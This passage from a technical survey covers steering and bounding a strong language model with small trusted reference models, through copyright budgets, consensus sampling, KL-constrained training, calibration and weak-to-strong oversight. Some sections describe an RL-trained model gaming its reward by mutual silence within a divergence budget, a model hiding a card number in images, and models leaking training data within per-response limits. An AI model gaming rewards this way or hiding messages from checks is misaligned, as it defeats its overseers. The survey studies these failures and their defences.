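Suppose the small tuned model is the trusted one in the three-token example. With equal weights, the square roots of the products are 0.35, 0.46 and 0.10, which rescale to 0.38 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.11 for C. This distribution is about 0.096 nats from the small tuned model, so an allowance of 0.1 is just enough. Using the generator's own probabilities would use 0.41 nats, which is possible only if earlier tokens left about 0.31 unused.

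Even with equal weights, A is 1.9 times as probable as under the trusted model. The KL divergence is small because B has become less probable. A maximum-divergence limit of 0.1 would limit A's probability to 0.22. He and colleagues also tested a version with this stricter measure, which gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency but a worse one for factual accuracy.

Their main test used passages from 16 copyrighted novels, three generators and two trusted models. They trained one of the trusted models, TinyComma, to share Llama 3.1's vocabulary. The other five pairs of generator and trusted model needed a byte-level version, built on the conversion method of Hayase and colleagues described earlier. They used six measures of overlap with the original text to assess how much each system copied. They counted a setting as highly protective if it closed at least 75% of the gap in copying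 between the generator and the trusted model.

The table gives the best scores among highly protective settings. The first number is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported, and the second is a judge model's rating of fluency out of five. TokenSwap, the strongest competing method on most pairs, takes the probabilities of common words from the small model and those of all other words from the large one.

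| Generator | Trusted model | Trusted model alone | TokenSwap | Anchored Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | TinyComma 1.8B | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.44 / 3.8 | 0.53 / 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Comma 7B | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.49 / 3.9 | 0.52 / 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | TinyComma 1.8B | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.37 / 3.8 | 0.48 / 4.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Comma 7B | 0.16 / 4.1 | 0.42 / 4.0 | 0.49 / 4.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | TinyComma 1.8B | 0.09 / 3.0 | 0.47 / 3.8 | 0.56 / 4.4 |
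| Llama 4 Scout | Comma 7B | 0.16 / 4.1 | Not protective enough | 0.56 / 4.5 |

Anchored Decoding did much better than the trusted model on facts, but its lead on fluency was much smaller when the trusted model was Comma 7B. Results got worse when the method no longer saved unused budget, and also when it no longer deducted budget for suspicious prompts. The deduction probably helps because most copying starts near the beginning of a response. For the pair of models with a shared vocabulary, generation took only about 1.1 times as long as with the generator alone.

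### Is the budget small enough to mean anything?

Anchored Decoding reduces copying, but its budget is usually too large to guarantee a reduction. In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, Vijayavallabh (2026) compares the budget K with a passage's *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of its probability under the trusted model. Once K reaches the surprisal, the upper bound on the probability of generating the passage is 1, so the system could recite it every time without breaking the limit.

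Vijayavallabh measured the surprisal of 758 protected passages, each 64 tokens long. The median was 205 nats, or about 3.2 per token. A setting taken from He and colleagues allows 3 nats per token and responses of up to 200 tokens, which gives a budget of 600 nats. This exceeds the surprisal of every passage, so the guarantee rules out none of them. A short extract is especially exposed because a system could in principle use the whole response's budget on it.

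A lower allowance of 0.5 nats gives a budget of 100 nats. This guarantees that the system recites a typical 50-token extract, with a surprisal of 160 nats, at most 63% of the time. In the main comparison, a judge model also rated the output at this setting no better than the trusted model's own.

In practice, the method protects more than it guarantees. Vijayavallabh ran it with generators that had memorised the test passages, and copying began only when the allowance reached 0.88 to 1.17 times the trusted model's surprisal per token. The guarantee stops covering 50-token extracts at a much smaller allowance.

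A budget can stay small if the trusted model writes the text. It produces n complete drafts, and any rule can be used to pick one. As with best-of-N, this makes a text at most n times as probable as before, so the maximum divergence is ln n at any length. For 64 drafts, that is 4.2 nats, and the bound on the probability of the typical 50-token extract is below 10^−67. Even when Vijayavallabh used a memorising model to select the drafts to which it assigned the highest likelihood, none of 100 protected passages appeared. In the main comparison, choosing among 64 drafts also improved the judge's ratings.

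However, choosing among drafts cannot add knowledge that the trusted model lacks. It scored 19% on trivia questions, compared with 62% for Anchored Decoding, although Anchored Decoding needed an allowance of 20 nats per token, at which it simply used the generator. Choosing among drafts also did worse in the general comparison when both methods had the same amount of computation. If the trusted model's training data accidentally includes protected text, choosing among drafts can also increase copying, by up to seven times in tests with deliberately contaminated models.

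### Consensus sampling

So far, someone has had to know which model to trust. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume only that at least s of several models are safe, without knowing which ones. Their method accepts or rejects whole outputs:

1. The software picks a model at random and has it write a complete output.
2. It computes the probability that each model gives this output.
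3. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all of them.
4. If it rejects the output, it starts again. After R rejections, it abstains and returns nothing.

Suppose there are three models and at least two are safe. One model gives an output a probability of 0.3, and the others give it 0.001. The two smallest probabilities average 0.001 and all three average 0.101, so the software accepts the output with probability 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. If two models give it 0.3 and one gives it 0.001, the software accepts it 75% of the time, so a low probability from one model can't block an output by itself.

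In any round, the chance of drawing a particular output is the average of all the models' probabilities for it. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability gives the average of the s smallest probabilities, which cannot exceed the average under the s safe models, whichever models those are. This guarantees that, over R rounds, the risk of any kind of harmful output is at most R times the safe models' average risk. R has the same role as e^K in near access-freeness, but it doesn't grow with the length of the text.

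Kalai and colleagues designed the method for dangers that inspecting an output cannot reveal, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. They tested it on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a 20-digit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would leak the number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never leaked it, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because the two sources that hid nothing were the same model and agreed completely, while the third gave all its probability to its own images, which made those images easy to distinguish from the others.

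Different language models agree much less, particularly over long texts. The method depends on *overlap*, which is calculated by taking the smaller of two safe models' probabilities for each possible output and adding these up. If two safe models differed at every token as the generator and the small tuned model do in the three-token example, their overlap on 100-token texts would be at most 0.905^100, or about 0.00005. The software would then almost always abstain, unless the third model agreed with one of them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect the method to work better for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers. Longer texts make this method less likely to give an answer, whereas they weaken the guarantee in Anchored Decoding.

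Reliable Consensus Sampling, a successor described in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), always returns an answer. After R failed rounds, it shortlists the rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities and returns the one to which the less cautious models give the most probability. In simulations with a minority of unsafe models, 83% of its attempts ended with a response from a safe model, compared with 20% for the original method. When the unsafe models colluded, the figures were 68% and 1%.

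These figures count an abstention as a failure. The original method abstained 72% of the time, so about 8% of its attempts ended with a response from an unsafe model, compared with 17% for the successor. With collusion, these shares rose to about 16% and 32%, respectively. The successor therefore gave many more safe responses but also about twice as many unsafe ones, which makes it worse if one harmful output matters more than several missing answers.

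The successor's proof of safety also relies on overlap. The proof adds a term to the original bound, equal to the chance that all R rounds fail times the risk of the fallback answer, and assumes this term is negligible. With an acceptance probability of 0.00005 per round and 100 rounds, the chance that every round fails is 99.5%, so nearly all the risk comes from the fallback.

### Copying verbatim within the limit

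Even a tight limit applies only to one response at a time. Aloni Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a near access-free model can leak its entire training set. In the proof, the trusted model is a fair coin, which contains no information about any book. The generator can be arbitrarily close to this coin and still leak a tiny amount of the training data in each response. For example, it could answer questions about individual bits of a book by flipping a slightly biased coin. A single answer reveals almost nothing, but a user who asks the same question thousands of times can work out the bit. A user with no knowledge of the data can reconstruct all of it this way with a probability above 99%.

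The other proof needs only one prompt. It concerns the method that takes the smaller of two models' probabilities. That method's budget depends on how much the models' probabilities differ, rather than being fixed in advance. Suppose one model has memorized a book and always outputs it when prompted with a summary of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. The other model wasn't trained on the book but gives its text a tiny probability, as it does to any text. The first model gives every other text a probability of zero, so only the book keeps a probability above zero. Rescaling then raises that probability to 1, which a fixed budget would prevent.

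Cohen built these models to fail and accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice. Cohen proposes a replacement that covers everything a user produces over a whole interaction. It requires that a user who would be unlikely to copy a work when using a model trained without it also be unlikely to copy it when using the real model. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of each example, meets this condition if no protected expression appears in more than one training item.

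### When the trusted model is only an imitation

For copyright, the trusted model can be one that has never seen the work. For behaviour in general, people usually trust a person, and the model only predicts what that person would do. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024; the first author is a different Cohen) argue that requiring a capable optimiser to stay close to such a prediction stops constraining it in unfamiliar situations. In their setting, training changes the generator's weights to maximise a reward while limiting its KL divergence from the predictive model.

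Part of the problem is that a generator can be close in KL divergence to a good imitation of a person but far from the person. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, but the imitation gives it a probability of 1%. The person's KL divergence from the imitation is then only 0.01 nats. A generator that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never would. Training the imitation makes the person's divergence from the imitation small, but safety depends on the generator's divergence from the person.

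The main argument concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives more weight to simpler ones. One hypothesis is that the person always behaves normally. Another is that they behave normally until some event that has never happened, then do whatever maximises the reward. Both hypotheses give the same predictions until the event, so no amount of data from before it can distinguish them.

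If the second hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe, the imitator gives it about 2^−20 as much weight, or roughly one part in a million. After the event, a generator that pursues only the reward diverges from the imitator by at most ln(2^20), or about 14 nats, in total, no matter how long it continues. More training data helps only by making the simplest unprecedented event harder to describe, which happens extremely slowly.

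Real models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open-weight base model. Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation, and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. The reward was an automatic classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The original Mixtral also served as the imitator, and they limited the teacher's total divergence from it to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens.

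The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a safe reward of 0.5, and mutual silence was a simple pattern for Mixtral to continue. The first few silences used most of the budget, after which staying silent used almost none of it. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies.

Ten nats over 256 tokens is only 0.04 per token, but it corresponds to the same factor of 22,000 as before. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The generator was therefore probably further from real teachers than from the model of them. GPT-3.5 chose the untrained model's conversations over the 10-nat version's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat version's 89% of the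 time. Making the conversations longer without raising the total budget did not make silence less frequent, and with 20 nats it became more frequent. A low divergence per token therefore does little to prevent a new pattern if the total is enough to start one.

The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can push an imitation into simple behaviour for a small, one-time penalty. It does not show that dangerous strategies for gaining reward are simple in the same way, because the behaviour it produced was silence, which is not catastrophic. The researchers also left out one 10-nat run in which the generator had not learned to gain much reward.

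The proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every reasonably plausible hypothesis about the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability under any of them. Suppose three hypotheses give action X probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and action Y probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The imitator gives X zero and Y 0.8, and uses the remaining 0.2 to ask a person for help. If the true description of the person is among the hypotheses, the imitator never overestimates an action's probability. A model that stays within 10 nats of the imitator then also stays within 10 nats of the person, even in unfamiliar situations.

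The imitator needs to ask for help less often over time, but nobody knows how to do the required computation for a real language model. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is strong reason to think the models cover all the important possibilities. The method would also prevent a generator from taking useful actions that no person would think of.

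## What goes wrong when the reference model is miscalibrated?

Every steering method uses the reference model's probabilities as given, and they can be wrong in different ways. They may be too sharp or too flat even when the model ranks the options sensibly. For example, it may give its top option a probability of 0.9 when 0.7 would be accurate. The model may also rank a bad option first with high probability, often on text unlike its training data. Or its probabilities may depend on surface features, so that one wording of a good answer gets a high probability and another with the same meaning gets a low one. Fixing one of these faults may not fix the others.

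### What tuning does to calibration

Sharpness is the easiest fault to measure. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open-weight models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, before and after the models were tuned. The tuned models answered in their usual chat format. The researchers took each model's confidence from its probabilities for the letters A to D, the same kind of number that a steering method uses. The table gives accuracy in per cent and expected calibration error in percentage points.

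| Model | Accuracy, untuned → tuned | Error, untuned | Error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 69.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 → 79.3 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 → 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 → 83.2 | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 → 58.1 | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 → 74.5 | 10.3 | 24.5 |

The average error rose from 6 to 22 points. Tuning itself accounts for 13 points of the rise and the chat format for the other 3. Size made no consistent difference among the untuned models, but the smaller tuned model was worse in all three families. This is a concern for proxy-tuning and related methods, which rely on a small tuned model.

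Free-form answers show the same pattern. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence on trivia questions as the average probability of the answer's tokens. The calibration error of tuned Qwen2.5 models was 34 points at 7 billion parameters, 27 at 14 and 32 billion, and 21 at 72 billion. In the OLMo 2 7B family, it was 16 points after training on example responses, 20 after preference training and 21 after reinforcement learning.

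*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* offers the explanation that pretraining and further training on example responses use the same loss, which rewards calibration, whereas training on preferences or rewards does not penalise overconfidence in this way. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the version trained on examples was much better calibrated than the version that also had preference training. The pairs that guided weak-to-strong search differ in the same way. The OLMo results suggest that training on examples also does some harm, but the two papers measure calibration differently. Tan and colleagues' average includes many easy words, whereas *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning.

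Small tuned models may be worse calibrated mainly because they are wrong more often, not because they are more confident. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) had models of several sizes state their confidence. The median was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task, so calibration improved with size only because accuracy rose toward a nearly constant level of confidence. Stated confidence is not the same as token probability, but the explanation fits the table, where Gemma 3 4B has both the lowest accuracy and the largest calibration error.

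Untuned models have the opposite fault in long texts, where their predictions become too uncertain. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared the uncertainty of base models' predictions while they wrote with their average loss on human text. The two should match, but uncertainty per token grew as the text got longer. Cao and colleagues attribute this to a build-up of errors, in which a model occasionally picks a rare token that makes its next predictions less certain. Larger models were hardly better on ordinary text but did improve on code. Instruction tuning reduced the uncertainty, and in the largest models it reduced it too much. Late in a long response, the tuned and untuned models in a reference pair could therefore be wrong in opposite directions, and their log-ratio would include a difference in confidence unrelated to what tuning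 was meant to teach.

### A pair with one sharpened half

The three-token example shows how sharpness affects proxy-tuning. Sharpening a model with a temperature of 0.5 squares its probabilities and rescales them. The small tuned model's 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 become 0.07, 0.91 and 0.02. The table gives the steered probabilities at a guidance strength of 1.

| Change to the small models | A | B | C |
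|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Both sharpened (temperature 0.5) | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Only the tuned one sharpened | 0.11 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Only the tuned one flattened (temperature 2) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

If both models are equally sharp, every log-ratio doubles, which is the same as raising the guidance strength to 2. Halving the strength would undo the damage. But the measurements above suggest that the tuned model is usually the only one that is much too sharp. In that case C collapses to 0.02, even though tuning never changed its probability. The reason is that a temperature of τ on the tuned model alone gives

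new log-ratio = old log-ratio + (1/τ − 1) × ln(tuned probability) + a constant

At τ = 0.5, the extra term is the logarithm of the small tuned model's probability. It brings back the general tendencies, including gaps in knowledge, that dividing by the untuned model was meant to cancel. No guidance strength removes this term. The fault is also hard to notice because the output still favours B and reads normally.

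The log-ratio can still be correct when calibration error is high. In the implicit-reward derivation, a tuned model should depart from the frequencies in ordinary text, and it departs further when the penalty β is small. Training is meant to sharpen the distribution toward high-reward outputs, and a lower guidance strength can moderate this effect. Sharpening is harmful when it instead favors outputs that the model already considered likely. Calibration error on exam questions doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of sharpening.

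### The same fault in other methods

Contrastive decoding can go wrong when the amateur is too sharp, because the method divides by the amateur's probabilities. Sharpening the small untuned model lowers its probability for C from 0.10 to 0.024. The generator's 0.10 is now 4.2 times as high, while the ratio for A is only 1.0, so C gets the highest score. A plausibility cutoff of 0.1 does not remove C, which is well above the resulting threshold of 0.06. With the milder formula and w = 0.5, C only rises from 0.10 to 0.19. A flat amateur is safer, since a completely flat one divides every token's probability by the same number and leaves the generator's ranking unchanged. Amateurs are usually untuned models, so contrastive decoding is less exposed to miscalibration than proxy-tuning, and its failures are easier to spot because they appear as strange word choices.

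Errors in the drafter do not change the output probabilities of exact speculative decoding. If the sharpened tuned model drafts for the generator, those probabilities remain 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, but the acceptance rate falls from 60% to 39%. This slows generation, and operators can detect the problem because they already monitor the acceptance rate. Reward-shifted sampling is designed to let the drafter's probabilities influence the output, so the same sharpening moves its output probabilities from 0.375, 0.525 and 0.10 to 0.30, 0.68 and 0.02, while the acceptance rate falls only from 82.5% to 77%. Lenience limits the damage. With a factor of 0.5, the probability of B cannot exceed 0.60, however sharp the drafter is.

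The effect of miscalibration on a gate depends on which model's confidence opens it. Nudging inserts the small guide model's most probable word. A guide that is too sharp does no harm by itself, because sharpening does not change which next token is most probable. If the generator is too sharp, however, it rarely triggers the guide, and the low intervention rate then looks like a sign that it needs no guidance. TUSA uses a supervisor whose verdicts are nearly always close to an even split. Sharpening them at a temperature of 0.5 roughly quadruples each confidence score, but TUSA compares each score with the recent average, which also quadruples, so the gate opens at almost the same places as before.

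Miscalibration affects the choice among candidates only if it changes their ranking. If sharpening roughly doubles the log-probabilities of both the tuned and untuned models, the log-ratios also roughly double and the same candidate wins. If only the tuned model becomes sharper, the ranking can change. In the earlier example, chunk X had log-probabilities of −12 under the tuned model and −15 under the untuned one, while the stock opening Y had −9 and −9.5, so X won by 3 to 0.5. Doubling the tuned model's log-probabilities changes the log-ratios to −9 for X and −8.5 for Y, so Y wins. This assumes that rescaling at each token shifts both scores equally. The log-ratio is now closer to raw likelihood, which favors bland text. The error is easy to miss because bland text doesn't look wrong, and selecting from more candidates strengthens the effect.

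Under a divergence cap, a trusted model that is too flat is more dangerous than one that is too sharp. In the three-token example, following the generator's own probabilities uses 0.41 nats of the budget. Sharpening the trusted model raises this to 1.09 nats, which forces the system to stay closer to the trusted model and makes the answers visibly worse. Flattening it with a temperature of 2 lowers the figure to 0.22 nats, so the same budget allows about twice as many departures of this kind from the trusted model. Flattening also weakens the guarantee. In the earlier example, a budget of 10 nats limited a once-in-a-billion harmful response to one in 45,000. If the trusted model gives that response a probability of one in a million, the limit is one in 45. The proof holds in both cases, but, like Cohen and colleagues' argument about imitation, it covers only the trusted model, not what that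 model is meant to represent.

### When the reference model is confidently wrong

Suppose the small tuned model's 0.70 for B is a mistake and A is the right token. Proxy-tuning then makes B the top choice, although the generator alone correctly ranked A first. Flattening the tuned model with a temperature of 2 still leaves B ahead, by 0.42 to 0.36. Lowering the guidance strength restores A only if the strength falls below about 0.47, and this weakens every correct intervention by the same factor.

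Small models often give wrong answers with high confidence. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' devices and found that 68% of its factual answers were wrong but came with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. The share for Llama 3.2 3B was 32 percentage points lower. Unfamiliar questions are one cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in training data and mislead some models. Models also make these mistakes when they know the answer. *HACK* (2025) studied cases in which a model answered a question correctly when asked directly, but gave a wrong answer with high certainty when the same question came in a different prompt.

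Steering may expose the reference model to more unfamiliar text, since that model has to continue passages written by a larger model with different habits. An unreliable guide can make the generator worse, as Gan and colleagues found when they tested Nudging. They used nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with guides of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and generators of 8 or 9 billion, on six benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness, science and safety. Guidance from Qwen3 1.7B made the larger Qwen model worse on every benchmark, while Llama and Gemma guides often helped generators from either of those two families.

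The clearest pattern was lower scores when the guide intervened more, a correlation that was statistically significant on three benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), TruthfulQA and XSTest (a safety test). Results were generally worse when the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens. Gan and colleagues explain this as a cascade. The generator's confidence is low at hard positions, where a small guide is often wrong too. A wrong suggestion, such as a plus sign instead of a minus, leads to text that lowers the generator's confidence, which triggers the guide again.

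They first checked whether mismatched vocabularies could be responsible, by measuring how often the guide's suggestion was among the generator's 50 most probable tokens. This overlap did not predict performance on any benchmark. With only nine pairs of models, a correlation had to reach about 0.67 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. But on five of the six benchmarks the correlation was slightly negative, and a vocabulary problem should have made it positive.

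They then tried rejecting all guidance once it exceeded 15% of the tokens. The next table gives the percentage correct on 100 school word problems, along with the results of their own method, BlendIn.

| Guide → generator | Tokens from the guide | Nudging | Capped at 15% | BlendIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B → Llama 3.1 8B | about 22% | 27 | 25 | 31 |
| Qwen3 1.7B → Gemma 2 9B | about 23% | 54 | 46 | 56 |
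| Gemma 3 1B → Llama 3.1 8B | about 15% | 59 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama 3.2 1B → Gemma 2 9B | about 10% | 67 | 58 | 67 |

The cap lowered the score in all four cases, including the one where the guide supplied only about 10% of tokens overall. Guidance tends to be densest near the start of a response, so a running cap may have cut off the guide after its first few words. Gan and colleagues conclude that frequent intervention is a symptom of bad guidance, not the cause of poor results.

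The correlation alone would not show that bad guidance is to blame either. A hard task could make the generator both less certain and less accurate, whatever the guide does. The table is better evidence because it compares two guides with the same generator and problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 59% with the Gemma guide and 27% with the Qwen guide, which also intervened more often. The guide clearly matters, but this doesn't establish the cascade. The Qwen guide's phrasing might make Llama uncertain even where its suggestions are correct. To separate the two explanations, one could replace individual suggestions with correct ones and count how many interventions follow.

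BlendIn keeps Nudging's gate but mixes the two models' probabilities when it opens. The guide's weight is

guide's top probability / (guide's top probability + generator's top probability) + 0.1 × generator's probability for the guide's top token

with a maximum of 1. The generator gets the remaining weight, and the software picks the most probable token in the mixture. If the generator's top probability is 0.35 and the guide's is 0.70, the guide's weight is at least 0.67.

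This formula uses the guide's probabilities without correcting for miscalibration. The gate opens only when the generator's top probability is below 0.4. The guide's top token then wins whenever the guide gives it a probability above about 0.63, whatever the rest of the two distributions look like. BlendIn can therefore override the guide's top token only below that threshold, and sharpening the guide's distribution pushes more of its mistakes above it.

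BlendIn's gains were small. The largest reported improvement, 50%, is a rise from 10 to 15 correct answers out of 100 on XSTest. On the full test sets, BlendIn improved three of nine results by at most two points, all within the margin of error. The paper's tables are also inconsistent. Nudging with Qwen guiding Llama scores 3% on XSTest in the sample of 100 and 52% on the full set, a gap too large to be chance. This inconsistency also weakens the XSTest correlation. A stricter filter, which accepted the guide's token only if it was among the generator's likely choices and the guide was more confident than the generator, did worse than BlendIn. On word problems, it lowered the score from 66 to 41 when one Gemma model guided another.

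The intervention rate may still be useful as a warning, because it can be computed without knowing the correct answers. It would miss a confidently wrong guide whose text the generator continues with low uncertainty.

### When the preference follows the wording

A log-ratio can be reliable on the kind of responses its pair of models was trained on but fail when the same content is worded differently. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares the log-ratio with an ordinary reward model, which computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Both start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

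The difference comes from how each score changes during training. When an ordinary reward model is trained to score a response higher, its scores also rise for other responses with similar internal representations, which tend to be similar in meaning. Raising a log-ratio means raising the probabilities of particular tokens. Since probabilities sum to one, other tokens must become less likely, and the largest drops can be in words that would fit equally well in the same place, such as synonyms.

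Suppose an untuned model's probabilities for the first word of a reply are 0.30 for "Yes", 0.30 for "Certainly" and 0.40 for "No". Tuning on examples that begin with "Yes" raises its probability to 0.60, and the other two fall in proportion, to 0.17 and 0.23. The log-ratio of tuned to untuned probability is 0.69 for "Yes" and −0.56 for both other words. Steering with this ratio pushes a generator that tends to agree by writing "Certainly" away from that word as strongly as from "No".

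In the paper's main experiment, the researchers trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on prompts asking whether they agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that expressed agreement, which training rewarded, and four that expressed disagreement. The ordinary reward model and the log-ratio both ranked these responses perfectly, even for new prompts. On paraphrases of the same responses, the ordinary reward model was still right every time, but the log-ratio was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had made the log-ratio score the paraphrased disagreement higher.

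That experiment is an extreme case because it used only eight responses. The paper also reports results from training six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on large preference datasets. The table shows how often each method ranked the better response higher.

| Training data | Test responses | Ordinary reward model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General conversation | Same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
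| General conversation | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General conversation | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Conversation and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The log-ratio was weaker when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. But it was the better of the two by 10 points when models trained on conversation had to judge mathematics and code. Sensitivity to wording therefore doesn't mean that log-ratios generalise badly in every respect.

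The paper also tests a rival explanation, that a log-ratio performs poorly because the model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its log-ratio picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, but the model could not produce any valid routes itself.

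These results matter most for proxy-tuning and weak-to-strong search, which apply the log-ratio between two small models to text from a larger generator. If the generator expresses good answers in words that the small models' training never rewarded, the log-ratio can be higher for a worse answer in more familiar words. Tests on standard questions with one-letter answers would not reveal this.

### Which remedies work

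Temperature scaling is the usual correction for sharpness. It sets the temperature to the value at which a model's probabilities best fit a set of examples with known answers. If a tuned model is uniformly too sharp, this removes the extra term in the log-ratio and restores C in the three-token example.

But the right temperature depends on the task. For Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence, *Provable Limits* found a best temperature of 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. For Gemma 3 4B, the values were 3.24 and 57.8, and a temperature of 57.8 leaves almost no preference. When Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions and applied it to another, calibration error was 9 points higher on average. Even well-calibrated models show a trade-off. In *Chinese Decision* (2026), a single temperature reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's overall error from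 1.26 to 0.98 points but raised its error on financial questions from 1.40 to 1.77.

Adjusting the temperature cannot change a model's ranking of the options. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) rescaled models' logits for yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A higher temperature made Gemma's confidence more accurate, but every wrong answer stayed wrong, and confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

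When there are no labelled examples, a tuned model can be calibrated against its untuned version. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, chose a temperature that brought the tuned model's probabilities close to the untuned model's, using only questions on which the two chose the same answer. On the other questions, the untuned model's confidence is in a different answer, and including them made the tuned model underconfident. The method cut Gemma 3 12B's calibration error on MMLU from 23.7 to 8.6 points, slightly lower than the 9.8 from a temperature fitted using the correct answers. However, it leaves out the cases where the two models disagree, which are the ones that matter most for steering.

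Tan and colleagues instead used the untuned model to score the tuned model's answers. Average error over five datasets and three models fell from 37 to 16 points, though it was still 21 to 32 points on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. This works for judging whether an answer is true, but the untuned model cannot replace the tuned half of a reference pair, because the log-ratio of a model to itself is zero.

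Developers who train their own reference model can prevent some of the damage. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), ordinary preference training made a Mistral 7B model's calibration much worse on MMLU and TruthfulQA. A modified version that discourages the model from concentrating its probability on a few responses made it better calibrated than before preference training, with similar accuracy.

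Neither these methods nor weighting by confidence identifies a reference model that is confidently wrong. Asking the model again may not help. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that some high-certainty errors recur across settings and that existing safeguards catch few of them. Consulting a second model helps only if its mistakes differ from the first model's.

Comparison with correct answers can expose such errors. In *BAS* (2026), a correction fitted to a held-out set of factual questions reduced calibration error from between 60 and 90 points to low single figures, and small sets were enough for most of the gain. According to the paper, this depends on how closely the set resembles real use. For steering, the held-out set should contain text the generator actually writes, including paraphrases of good and bad answers, and the check should compare the steered output with each model's output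 alone. This check would catch both the Qwen guide's failures and a log-ratio that reverses when the wording changes. It would still miss confident errors on kinds of text that nobody thought to include. *CALIBER* (2026) found that calibration on unfamiliar tasks remains difficult even for models trained specifically for it.

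## Could a weaker model oversee a stronger one this way?

Comparing a steered system's output with correct answers can reveal a bad reference model, but only if someone knows the answers. A small trusted model would be most useful when nobody knows them because the stronger model's work is too difficult for people to check. Steering succeeds if it improves responses on average, but oversight has to catch the particular responses in which the stronger model is wrong or conceals something, even if they are rare. For example, if one program in a thousand contains a hidden flaw, steering could improve the other 999 without removing that flaw.

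### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned the question into an experiment at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. *Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when the larger model becomes more accurate than the small one that taught it. As a ceiling, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, and calculated

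performance gap recovered = (score with weak labels − small model's score) / (score with correct labels − small model's score)

If the small model scores 60, and the large one scores 70 when trained on weak labels and 80 when trained on correct ones, training on weak labels has recovered half of the gap between 60 and 80.

On 22 language classification tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest supervisor, median recovery was about 25%, but it rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded the large model for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. Results were much worse on the task closest to oversight, predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer, where the large models usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

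Burns and colleagues suggest that the labels only have to show the large model which task to do, because it already learned how in pretraining. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), an essay with the same title as their paper, compares this to learning from a textbook full of typos. A student who considers only grammatical sentences can't learn the typos, so they learn something better than the book. But a capable enough student could learn the typos too. The essay therefore predicts that the effect will disappear as the gap between the models grows, and also that the best human performance in the pretraining data will be a rough ceiling.

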